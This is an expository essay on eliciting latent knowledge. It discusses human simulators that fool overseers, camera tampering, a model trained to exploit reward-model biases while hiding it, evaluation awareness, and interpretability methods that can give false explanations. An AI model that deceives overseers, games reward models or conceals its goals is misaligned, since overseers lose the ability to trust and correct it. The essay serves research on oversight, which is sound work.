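Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem with an imagined AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI controls a building full of sensors and locks that is too complicated for the owner to run. The core of the AI is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would show next. People rate the predicted videos, a model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI carries out the actions whose video the model rates highest.

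A search through complicated plans may find one that swaps the diamond for a fake or feeds the camera a false picture, and the predicted video would still show the diamond in place. Extra cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them. A capable enough AI might fool them all, and it seems dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that is supposed to guard it.

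The predictor must represent the tampering in some way, or it could not predict what a rigged camera would show. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a model to report such facts. The basic proposal is to add a reporter, an extra piece of network that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" If the answers were truthful, an overseer could reject a bad plan without understanding how the tampering worked.

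To train the reporter, people need cases in which they know the answer. They could let a weak AI run the vault, using plans simple enough for people to follow, and then label what happened. They would then hope that the reporter stayed honest about plans nobody can follow.

### Two reporters that give the same answers

Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. They describe two reporters that this training could produce.

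The direct translator converts the values of the predictor's variables into values of the person's variables. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and looks up whether that point counts as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor. It works out what a person would conclude from them and gives that answer.

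Suppose any fault in the camera is so well hidden that people believe the picture. The two reporters then answer "Is the diamond in the room?" as follows.

| | Camera shows a diamond | Camera shows no diamond |
|---|---|---|
| **Diamond present** | Translator: yes. Simulator: yes. | Translator: yes. Simulator: no. |
| **Diamond absent** | Translator: no. Simulator: yes. | Translator: no. Simulator: no. |

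People can label a case correctly only when the picture is right, which is the case in the top-left and bottom-right cells. The two reporters give different answers only in the cells where people are wrong, so no amount of correctly labelled data can distinguish them.

Adding examples of obvious tampering doesn't help distinguish the human simulator from the direct translator. Suppose a clumsy robber tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens in full view. The camera then shows a diamond that isn't there, but a person watching would see the trick. The human simulator, which imitates that person, therefore answers "no" when asked whether the diamond is there, and so does the direct translator.

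Accidentally adding the hidden cases to the training data would make things worse. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and get 10 wrong because the camera footage misleads them. The human simulator would match all 1,000 labels and the direct translator only 990, so training would favour the simulator. If an AI then chose plans based on the simulator's answers, it would again have a reason to fool people.

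### Attempts to separate them

Christiano and colleagues test training methods through a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" describes a possible case where it would fail. One plausible failure is enough to reject the method. They set this standard because a method that works on today's systems might stop working soon after AI surpasses people, leaving little time to find another.

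One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the case herself. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of, and she exploits one of them. An observer might consider only a few others and conclude that nothing was wrong. A reporter that imitated this observer would get the case wrong, so training would reject it. But training would not reject a reporter that imitated a tireless observer who checks all hundred flaws, and that reporter would still miss an attack based on some fact about transistors that nobody knows.

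AI assistants might help people discover such facts. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest, but reply that training a system to predict something may cost much less than training one to explain it. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might cost far less to train than a system that could tell people why a protein folds as it does. The developers would then run out of money before people understood everything the predictor represents, and a reporter could imitate the best-informed people the developers could afford.

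Developers could also use something other than the labels to choose between reporters. They might pick the reporter $r$ that minimises

$$L(r)+\lambda\,C(r),$$

where $L$ is its error on the labelled cases, $C$ is a penalty and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. The two reporters have the same $L$, so the one with the smaller penalty wins. If $C$ measures complexity, the direct translator seems to have the advantage, because it needs only a dictionary, while the human simulator needs a whole model of how a person thinks. However, the dictionary may grow as the AI's world model grows, and the model of the person stays the same size. For a large enough AI, the penalty could pick the simulator.

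A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness, but Christiano and colleagues found it more promising because the direct translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached. The time this saves might increase as the predictor grows.

Another penalty targets reporters that use variables the predictor computes late. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator apparently has to wait for the finished video. The breaker replies with a robber who first rigs the camera so well that nobody could ever notice, and who will take the diamond only if the rigging succeeds. When he finishes rigging it, the predictor can already predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, but it has not yet computed whether he will steal it. A reporter that saves time by using the first available conclusion would answer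 that the diamond is safe.

These counterexamples show that a bad reporter could survive each method, not that real training would produce one. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues thought many promising approaches remained unexplored, and they did not claim that the problem was unsolvable.

### When no variable corresponds to the diamond

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers a harder case, in which people adopt whichever world model makes the best predictions. They would then understand as much as the predictor does, and could label cases that had fooled them before. But the best model might have no variables for "diamond" or "robber", so someone who reasoned with it could predict the video perfectly and still not know how to answer a question about the diamond.

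In the mildest version of the problem, the human concept is spread across many of the AI's variables. An AI that tracks atoms has no single variable for "the diamond is there", but the positions of the atoms determine whether it is. A direct translator exists, although it may be very long.

Translating the AI's predictions faithfully is harder if the AI makes them at a level that leaves out what people care about. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that forecasts society from alien principles about how ideas spread, without referring to any individual's beliefs or preferences. They think someone could still derive predictions about individuals from those principles, and the AI should be good at predicting what individuals will say. But a human simulator also works by predicting what people will say, so simulating a human may be easier for a reporter than translating.

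In an extreme case, a predictor might use statistical shortcuts to predict the picture from the actions without ever determining where the diamond is, so there would be no latent knowledge to elicit. Christiano and colleagues restrict their problem to cases where the AI understands the question, its answer is plainly wrong, and it has the information to know that. This excludes a predictor that relies entirely on shortcuts, but the overseer would still need to know whether the diamond was there. The most faithful answer she could get would be that the AI's model doesn't determine whether it is.

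They worry most about messy mismatches, in which the AI's variables are neither more detailed nor more general than human ones and may not look like concepts. They point out that people can recognise only some of the computation inside a large language model.

Christiano and colleagues also give a reason to hope that people can match a model's variables to human concepts. Suppose the aliens who run a simulation of our universe gave us the code. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover its rules by doing science, but with the code and the resulting video side by side, they might match the variables to familiar objects within a few years. The right match might be obvious once someone found it. This didn't satisfy Christiano and colleagues, who wanted a procedure for recognising the right match in any model. The theory of natural latents can guarantee that a match exists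 for some concepts, but not that training will find a reporter that uses it.

### What the impossibility result proves

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, using causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with extra variables for an agent's decisions and rewards. In their main example, an AI receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the measurements, but the developers have no record of it, so they cannot directly reward the AI for being right about it.

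The paper distinguishes truthfulness from honesty. An answer $D$ to a question about a variable $Y$ is truthful if $D=Y$. It is honest if it is the value that the AI's own model makes most probable, given its observations $o$:

$$D=\arg\max_y P_{\text{AI}}(Y=y\mid o)$$

A football referee who trusts linesmen with 99% accuracy will sometimes make an honest call that isn't truthful.

Friedl and colleagues first prove that if an AI's observations are enough to determine $Y$, and the AI is capable enough, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. The proof builds on Richens and Everitt's theorem that an agent that performs almost optimally under every change to its environment must have an almost accurate causal model of that environment. If the observations actually determine the value of $Y$, the agent's model must therefore give the true value a probability close to 1. Any probability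 above one half is enough to make that value the agent's best guess.

Developers who can evaluate answers correctly can therefore encourage honesty by rewarding true answers. This often works even when the AI is unsure of the truth, because its best guess is still the answer most likely to earn the reward. However, the theorem assumes that the AI's answers affect only its reward. A vault reporter's answers would help decide which plan went ahead, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it, although other researchers have partly extended Richens and Everitt's result to such cases.

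The negative results are about an evaluator who can be wrong and who rewards the AI when its answer matches her best guess, $E$. If she makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, like the 10 cases in which the camera fooled people, every agent that performs optimally in training will give her answer instead of its own. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an evaluation simulator, since the evaluator need not be human.

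The impossibility theorem covers the case where the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. For example, an engineer might label a set of programs correctly but would miss subtler bugs in others. The goals of matching the truth ($D=Y$) and matching the evaluator ($D=E$) then lead to the same optimal behaviour throughout training but different behaviour afterwards. If the training method does not favour any one of the agents that perform optimally in training, it may therefore produce an evaluation simulator.

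The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The theorem proves that honesty isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't show that dishonesty is likely. Real training methods favour some agents over others that score equally well, because a network's design and starting point make some solutions easier to reach. It isn't known whether they favour honest agents. The penalties that Christiano and colleagues tried were meant to make training favour honest agents. Methods that use the AI's internal state as well as its answers could do the same, and Friedl and colleagues hope that others will try them.

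They also assume that the AI and the environment share the same set of variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. They acknowledge that this sets ontology mismatch aside, and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that matches nothing in one's world model. Without this assumption, the negative result still holds, because a method that works in general would also have to work when the variables are shared. But the positive result no longer applies, because it requires the AI to have a best guess about $Y$.

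Even with shared variables, an honest answer in this sense leaves out how confident the AI is, which an overseer needs to know. The AI should answer "safe" whether it gives the diamond a 51% or a 99% chance of being safe, but the overseer might want to rate plans with those two chances very differently.

### Turning activations into text

Training on people's answers can produce a human simulator, so a training signal that comes from the internal state itself would help. Researchers at Anthropic introduced one in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The method starts with a language model's activations $h$ at one point in a text, usually taken about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives $h$ and writes a short description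 $t$. Another, shortened copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces a reconstruction $\hat h(t)$ of the activations.

Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a close reconstruction, while the reconstructor learns from its errors. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\hat h(t)\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

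A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activations $\bar h$, and a score of 1 is perfect.

The verbalizer writes nonsense at first because it has never received activations as input in this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training it to produce summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text that led up to each activation. This gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4, which training for reconstruction then raised to between 0.6 and 0.8.

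The verbalizer begins as something like a human simulator because the summaries teach it to write what a reader would say about the text, whether or not the model represents the same thing. Training for reconstruction should then move it towards what is in the activations. Unlike the methods in the impossibility theorem, this process doesn't depend only on the model's behaviour.

Some of the descriptions led to discoveries that people could check by other means. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English messages in Russian or another language. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to the other language long before the model began its answer, sometimes before the message contained any plausible clue. Researchers suspected a fault in the training data and found examples where someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

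Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behavior would change to match. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". The description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations. At a high enough strength, this worked about half the time, and the most common endings became "mouse" and "house".

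That edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. Another test avoids this problem. Researchers told the model in a system prompt that even numbers would earn a reward, then had the user ask for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and applied the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The edit contained no odd numbers, so this is better evidence that the words in the descriptions meant roughly what a human reader would think they meant.

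### A good score can come from false text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that nothing in the reconstruction goal requires the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activations. If a verbalizer wrote "the diamond is there" whenever the model represented the diamond as missing, and "the diamond is missing" whenever the model represented it as present, the reconstructor would learn the swap. The score could be perfect, yet every description would mislead the overseer.

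Researchers looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was probably not relying on details of wording that a human reader would ignore. But this test might not reveal the swap, because a false claim such as "the diamond is there" remains false when it is reworded or translated. To detect the swap, researchers have to compare the claims with facts they know independently.

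Many of the claims are false. In one case the model was reading about Korean historical records, and the description named a source that the text did not mention. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 post from the MATS research training programme, the Opus 4.6 verbalizer's claims were right 64% of the time about the theme of a text, 28% about named entities, and 24% about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the overall rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while reconstruction improved.

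The post also reports a direct test of whether good reconstruction requires true descriptions. Its researchers trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They started training one on ordinary summaries written by Claude, and the other on summaries in which they had told Claude to make every statement false. They later had Claude Opus 4.8 split the verbalizers' descriptions of 1,000 new texts into claims and judge whether each was true of the text.

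| Initial summaries | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | True claims before | True claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two verbalizers' final scores are almost the same, although one made about ten times as many true claims as the other. Reinforcement learning also improved the ordinary verbalizer's score while making it less accurate.

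The post suggests two explanations. Descriptions usually end with a paragraph about the text's last word or word fragment, and Claude tended to quote it correctly even when told to make everything else up. That paragraph may carry most of the useful information, since an autoencoder trained on it alone reached 0.67. The false claims might also vary with the text in ways the reconstructor can learn to decode, much like the swapped messages about the diamond.

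Training removed claims that were useless for reconstruction. In another run, the researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every initial summary. The verbalizer stopped writing it within 100 steps, about 12% of the way through reinforcement learning. Because the sentence was the same in every description, it gave the reconstructor no information and used up limited space. A false claim could survive if it varied consistently with what was being described, because it would then help the reconstructor.

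The experiment used a small, fairly old model and only 20,000 documents, so larger autoencoders may do better. Opus 4.6's autoencoder was much more accurate despite a lower reconstruction score of 0.61, which is further evidence that the score doesn't measure accuracy. The post concludes that an autoencoder's explanations "need not be believable".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat the score as proof of meaning either. They recommend reading descriptions for general themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at several points in a text, and checking important conclusions with other methods. Deleting true claims from a description usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show which individual claims were true. This is a serious problem for an overseer who may need to rely on a single claim, such as that the diamond is still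 there.

A high score can also hide an important omission. If the fact that the diamond is missing accounts for half a percent of the variance in the activations, leaving it out could lower the score by as little as 0.005. At a score of 0.7, 30% of the variance is missing from the reconstruction. The score doesn't show how much of this is the untranslated remainder, including any alien concepts, how much is noise, and how much is information that the verbalizer could have put into words but didn't.

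### Claims about what the model believes

People can check a claim about a text by reading the text, but they have no such record for a claim about what a model represents and never writes. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is about claims of the second kind. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that their error rates cover only claims about the text.

The researchers approached the harder kind indirectly, by studying whether Opus 4.6 represented that it was being tested. For each transcript, they took descriptions at 50 random points in the model's response and counted the transcript if any description referred to a test. The rate was 4% on ordinary coding sessions and above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate rose when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards a representation of being tested, and fell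 when they pushed them away from it. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic left the rate the same or lowered it.

This is good evidence that the descriptions track something real, but it doesn't establish how strongly the model represented it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. On one evaluation, where the model had a chance to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions revealed suspicion of a test less often than the model's own writing did. So an overseer could use the descriptions to compare two sets of cases, but she would have trouble using them to rate a single outcome.

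An overseer might prefer to ask a direct question. Activation oracles are models trained to answer questions about activations, so they resemble the reporter that Christiano and colleagues had in mind. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built some by further training their verbalizers on questions whose answers were known from instructions in the original prompt. As in the vault example, people could supply answers only for the easy cases.

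The oracles' scores rose or fell by as much as 10% when researchers reworded a question. In a test about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident but made-up and irrelevant explanation about memorable brand names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the oracles' made-up explanations harder to recognise than the verbalizer's, because a question already suggests what a plausible answer would be.

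### Labels for sparse features

Sparse autoencoders find features but don't name them. A person or a language model has to look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and write a label, such as "recipes that include chocolate". Researchers can score the label by checking whether another model can use it to predict which new inputs will activate the feature.

A good score of this kind is evidence that the label describes when the feature is active. Work by Menon and colleagues suggests that it doesn't show that the network makes much use of the feature. The label may also reflect the input more than anything the network has learned. One control is to repeat the procedure on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing about dogs, but texts about dogs still produce different activations from texts about cheese, so some of its features could be labeled accurately.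 If the trained network's labels scored no better than the random network's, their scores would not be evidence of what the trained network had learned.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared feature labels with verbalizer descriptions in an auditing test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately trained to have a hidden goal. Its training included made-up documents about 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The model then learned to exploit 47 of these biases while concealing that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find out that the model knew its odd behaviour exploited these biases.

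Agents that could read the verbalizer's descriptions sometimes succeeded without seeing any of the model's training data. Sparse features did not reliably help. They revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them. In earlier work, Bricken and colleagues found that agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but not with one trained without the made-up documents. An overseer who reads a list of labelled features could therefore miss a concept that was rare in the autoencoder's training data, even if every label is correct.

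The verbalizer had an advantage because it began as a copy of the model under investigation. The made-up documents were not in the autoencoder's training data, but the model's weights already contained traces of them. When the verbalizer mentioned reward-model biases, the information could therefore have come from the activations or from its own weights. The difference may not matter to an auditor looking for a hidden goal, but it matters to an overseer asking about one predicted outcome, who needs to know what the model represents about that outcome rather than general facts about the model.

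### Concepts that are close to being spoken

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, is another way to find words for internal states. A function's Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Pierucci and colleagues describe the lens as identifying patterns of activity that make particular words more likely to appear later in the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of these patterns J-space. It covers only the part of the model's activity that can influence what the model says.

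To a linear approximation, adding a small pattern $v$ to the activations changes the scores of later words by $Jv$. The largest entries in $Jv$ give the words most closely linked to the pattern. If $Jv$ is close to zero, the pattern gets no words, but it could still matter. For example, in an AI that both runs a vault and answers questions, one pattern might control the locks without affecting any answer.

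The lens avoids the verbalizer's problem of inventing details, because the words come from the model's own output. But it shows what a pattern makes the model likely to say, which can differ from what the pattern represents. A pattern that makes "safe" more likely might represent that the diamond is safe, or that people will believe it is. The lens would give both patterns the same word, so an overseer could not use that word to tell a direct translator from a human simulator.

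Pierucci and colleagues see J-space as a concrete way to investigate how much of a model's internal organisation can be put into words. An alien concept might lie entirely outside J-space, or partly inside it as a pattern that makes dozens of unrelated words slightly more likely. In the second case, the overseer would have an accurate list of words but still not know what they had in common.

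## Teaching people the machine's concepts

According to the second half of premise 3, people can't learn an AI's alien concepts well enough to rate outcomes with them. People do sometimes learn concepts that nobody used to have, such as transfinite numbers, but they learn them from teachers who can explain them. With a neural network, they would have only its activations and behaviour to learn from. The most direct evidence on whether people can learn concepts this way comes from chess.

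### Finding concepts that people lack

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any person. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues still found many strong correspondences between human concepts and the representations the network developed during training (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022).

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for machine knowledge that people lack. The journal version is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). They treat human knowledge $H$ and machine knowledge $M$ as overlapping sets. (Pierucci and colleagues use $H$ only for the overlap.) Most interpretability research studies the overlap, $M\cap H$, but Schut and colleagues wanted concepts from $M-H$, which only the machine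 has. Their example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a strong move that surprised Lee and the commentators.

AlphaZero combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that tries out possible continuations. For any position, the search produces a preferred line of play and several worse ones. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept is a direction $v$ in the activations of one layer, and that the preferred line has more of the concept than a worse line does. If $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the activations $t$ moves into the two lines, they look for

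$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^-\ \text{ for all } t\le T.$$

The L1 norm $\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$. Minimising it sets most entries to zero, which keeps irrelevant information out of the concept. A vector of all zeros would satisfy the inequality as written, so any practical version needs a margin. Suppose a layer had three activations, and the preferred line raised the first by 2, lowered the second by 1 and left the third unchanged. With a margin of 1, both $(0.5,0,0)$ and $(0,-1,0)$ satisfy the constraint, but the first has the smaller norm, so the concept would be whatever the first activation measures.

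One pair of lines would leave far too many possible vectors, so they also compare the preferred line with worse lines that branch off a move or more later. They reverse the inequality for plans that work by preventing something. They ignore pairs of lines that AlphaZero rates about equally, because the choice between them may be arbitrary.

### Filtering for teachable and new concepts

Many of the resulting vectors represent familiar ideas or fit only one position. To find useful ones, Schut and colleagues tried teaching each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of these positions, then measured how often it chose the final version's move in positions it had not seen. They rejected 97.6% of the candidates at this stage.

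After 50 passes through a small set of examples, students reached a level on the surviving concepts that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play. But students trained on a concept's positions also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did, so some of what they learned was probably general chess skill.

To test for novelty, Schut and colleagues ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network. In one late layer, the activations from 17,184 positions spanned 7,857 independent directions for the human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the $k$ main directions of each set, $u^h_i$ for human games and $u^a_i$ for AlphaZero's, and compared the errors:

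$$\text{novelty}=\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^k\beta_i u^h_i\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^k\gamma_i u^a_i\Big\rVert^2$$

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that passed the first filter.

Both sets of activations come from AlphaZero's network, so the score compares human games with AlphaZero's games, not human concepts with AlphaZero's concepts. Grandmasters might understand an idea but avoid it because they think it is bad. The score is a reasonable way to find candidates, but it can't establish that a concept is new to people.

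A different chess network provides weaker evidence of unfamiliar concepts. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50–65%. The researchers describe this as a drift towards alien representations. The lower accuracy could also occur because the network drops familiar concepts after using them, or stores them in a form that is harder to read.

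### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters who had each won a world championship title. In phase 1, each player tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In phase 2, the players saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In phase 3, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to phases 1 and 3 at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to.

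| Grandmaster | Solved in phase 1 | Solved in phase 3 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The journal version lists a 6% rise for the fourth player, which doesn't match the counts. Together, the players solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2.

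On one concept, a player's score rose from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4. In one of the phase 1 puzzles, the player had moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero moved the bishop to g5, where Black can attack it by pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the position of Black's king, which justifies a detour that looks like a waste of time. White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

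Schut and colleagues could describe this concept only roughly, as exploiting weaknesses in the opponent's position and improving the placement of one's own pieces. They also calculated how it related to known concepts and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. They accept that it may not be clear what the puzzles have in common. The player may therefore have begun to use a concept that nobody can define. Such a skill could be real, but an overseer who relied on it would have trouble explaining her ratings to others.

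### How much the grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would require a larger one. They describe no control group for the human players, although they had one for the student networks. In phase 2, four other grandmasters could have served as controls by studying random positions from AlphaZero's games. Equal improvement in both groups would have meant that the players were learning AlphaZero's general style rather than particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that phase 2 may have primed the players to look for strange moves, but argue that players this strong already look for them.

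They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. If scores rose on 8 concepts, fell on 2 and the total gain was 11 puzzles, the standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least about 0.3. The gain might still be statistically significant, but it is much less certain than it would be with a standard error of 0.12. A test that counts only the 8 rises and 2 falls gives $p\approx0.11$. Each phase had four puzzles per concept, so an easy batch in phase 3 could also account for some of the rises.

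Players had to choose AlphaZero's move to solve a puzzle, so they would have failed if they found a different move that was just as strong, and passed even if they chose AlphaZero's move for the wrong reason. The three phases also don't show whether the players still had the concepts a month later or used them in their own games.

The study is still evidence against the strongest version of premise 3. Some of AlphaZero's ideas were new enough that world champions missed them, and examples alone seem to have helped the champions find similar ideas. But Schut and colleagues had already discarded every concept they couldn't teach to a network, so eight rises out of 13 are weak evidence of how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. The concepts in the study also combined familiar elements such as weaknesses and sacrifices, so they were probably undiscovered or unwieldy rather than untranslatable.

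### Understanding a concept and valuing it

Chess players already agree that winning is good. The grandmasters needed AlphaZero's concepts only as a means of winning, and no puzzle required them to decide whether they wanted more of a concept for its own sake. The study therefore tests whether people can understand a machine's concept but leaves open whether they can value outcomes described in it.

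In chess, people can also judge an outcome without learning the concept. Someone who can't follow the queen sacrifice can play the game to the end and see who won. This is the favourable case in Sotala's approach, where a new concept matters only through consequences that people already understand. Teaching is most important when the thing a new concept describes matters in its own right, as the lives of the creatures above Flatland do. A person who had just learned such a concept would still have to work out what she thought of it, with no agreed result, like checkmate, to check her answer against.

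### Coining words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples, so they didn't need names for the concepts. An overseer would need names if she wanted to ask an AI about its concepts or discuss them with other people. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people should coin words both for human concepts they want to teach machines and for machine concepts they need to learn. A good new word is general enough to reuse but precise enough to be informative. People can also combine it with words they already know, as they combine "house" and "boat" in "houseboat".

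They hope new words will also reduce confirmation bias. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a "sentiment neuron", a single activation that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The name suggests the network had the human concept of sentiment. A new label, such as $\text{sentiment}_M$, would remind people that the network's concept may differ from the human one in ways nobody has yet found.

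Hewitt and colleagues concede that existing words may be enough to describe any new concept, but they defend coining new words because long descriptions are too cumbersome to use in conversation. This is a good argument for naming concepts that take many words to describe, but a name doesn't make a concept easier to understand. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a successful word must refer to something within the learner's reach. They take this idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who studied the gap between what a learner can do alone and what she can do with help.

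To add a word to a language model, researchers give the word its own embedding, or list of numbers. They add a request such as "Give me a ___ answer" to ordinary questions, with the new word in the blank. Each question $x$ comes with a chosen answer $y_c$ that shows the concept and a rejected answer $y_r$ that doesn't. Training then changes only the new word's embedding $E_w$, so as to make the chosen answers more likely than the rejected ones:

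$$\min_{E_w}\ \mathbb E\big[\mathcal L(x,y_c,y_r)\big]$$

Everything else in the model stays fixed, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

In one test, Hewitt and colleagues used this method to learn about a model's own standard of quality. They had Gemma, a small Google model, write several answers to each question and score them. They then trained a word, $\text{good}_M$, on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When they asked for an "extremely $\text{good}_M$" tiramisu recipe, the answer was effusive. When they asked for one that was "extremely not $\text{good}_M$", Gemma refused on safety grounds, which fits its tendency to give refusals its lowest scores. Over 50 samples of each kind, Gemma's scores averaged 3.8 out of 5 for "extremely $\text{good}_M$" and 3.2 for "extremely not $\text{good}_M$".

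This comes closer to what an overseer needs than the chess study does, because the concept is a standard for judging outcomes. But the difference in scores is modest, and people learned about the standard by reading recipes, which they could already judge.

### Asking a model what a new word means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could explain a new word in English. They trained words for seven simple concepts on Gemma-3-4B, using three sampled answers to each of 700 questions. They then asked the model twelve questions about each word, such as what kind of answers it describes. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the replies into one description. They also asked Gemma for one-word synonyms.

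They checked these explanations with plug-in evaluation, replacing the new word in the prompt with its explanation to see whether the model behaves the same way. In the table, 0% is Gemma's usual behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training examples.

| Concept | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
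| Single sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions work surprisingly well, given that nobody had trained Gemma to describe the words. But plug-in evaluation tests whether an explanation affects a model, and people may understand the explanation differently. Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for an early version of the single-sentence word. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut Gemini's median from 37 to 4. Few people would guess that "lack" meant "brief". Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

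Longer descriptions can have the same problem. The one for wrong answers was an instruction to respond with a randomly selected word or a string of characters, avoid complete sentences and include misspellings. It produced wrong answers even more reliably than the new word did, but a reader would probably conclude that the word meant "gibberish". Like the reconstruction score for natural language autoencoders, a high plug-in score doesn't guarantee that a human reader has learned the right concept. The method may also be flawed, because Hewitt and colleagues suspect that for the word "like", Gemini partly picked up on how often "like" appeared in Gemma's replies, not on how those replies described the new word.

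People already had all seven concepts, so they can tell that the gibberish description is misleading. In another experiment, Hewitt and colleagues came closer to a machine concept by training a word for answers that are more probable under Gemini than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word and 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt instead. The experiment tested only Gemma's use of the word, so it doesn't show whether people could learn what these answers had in common.

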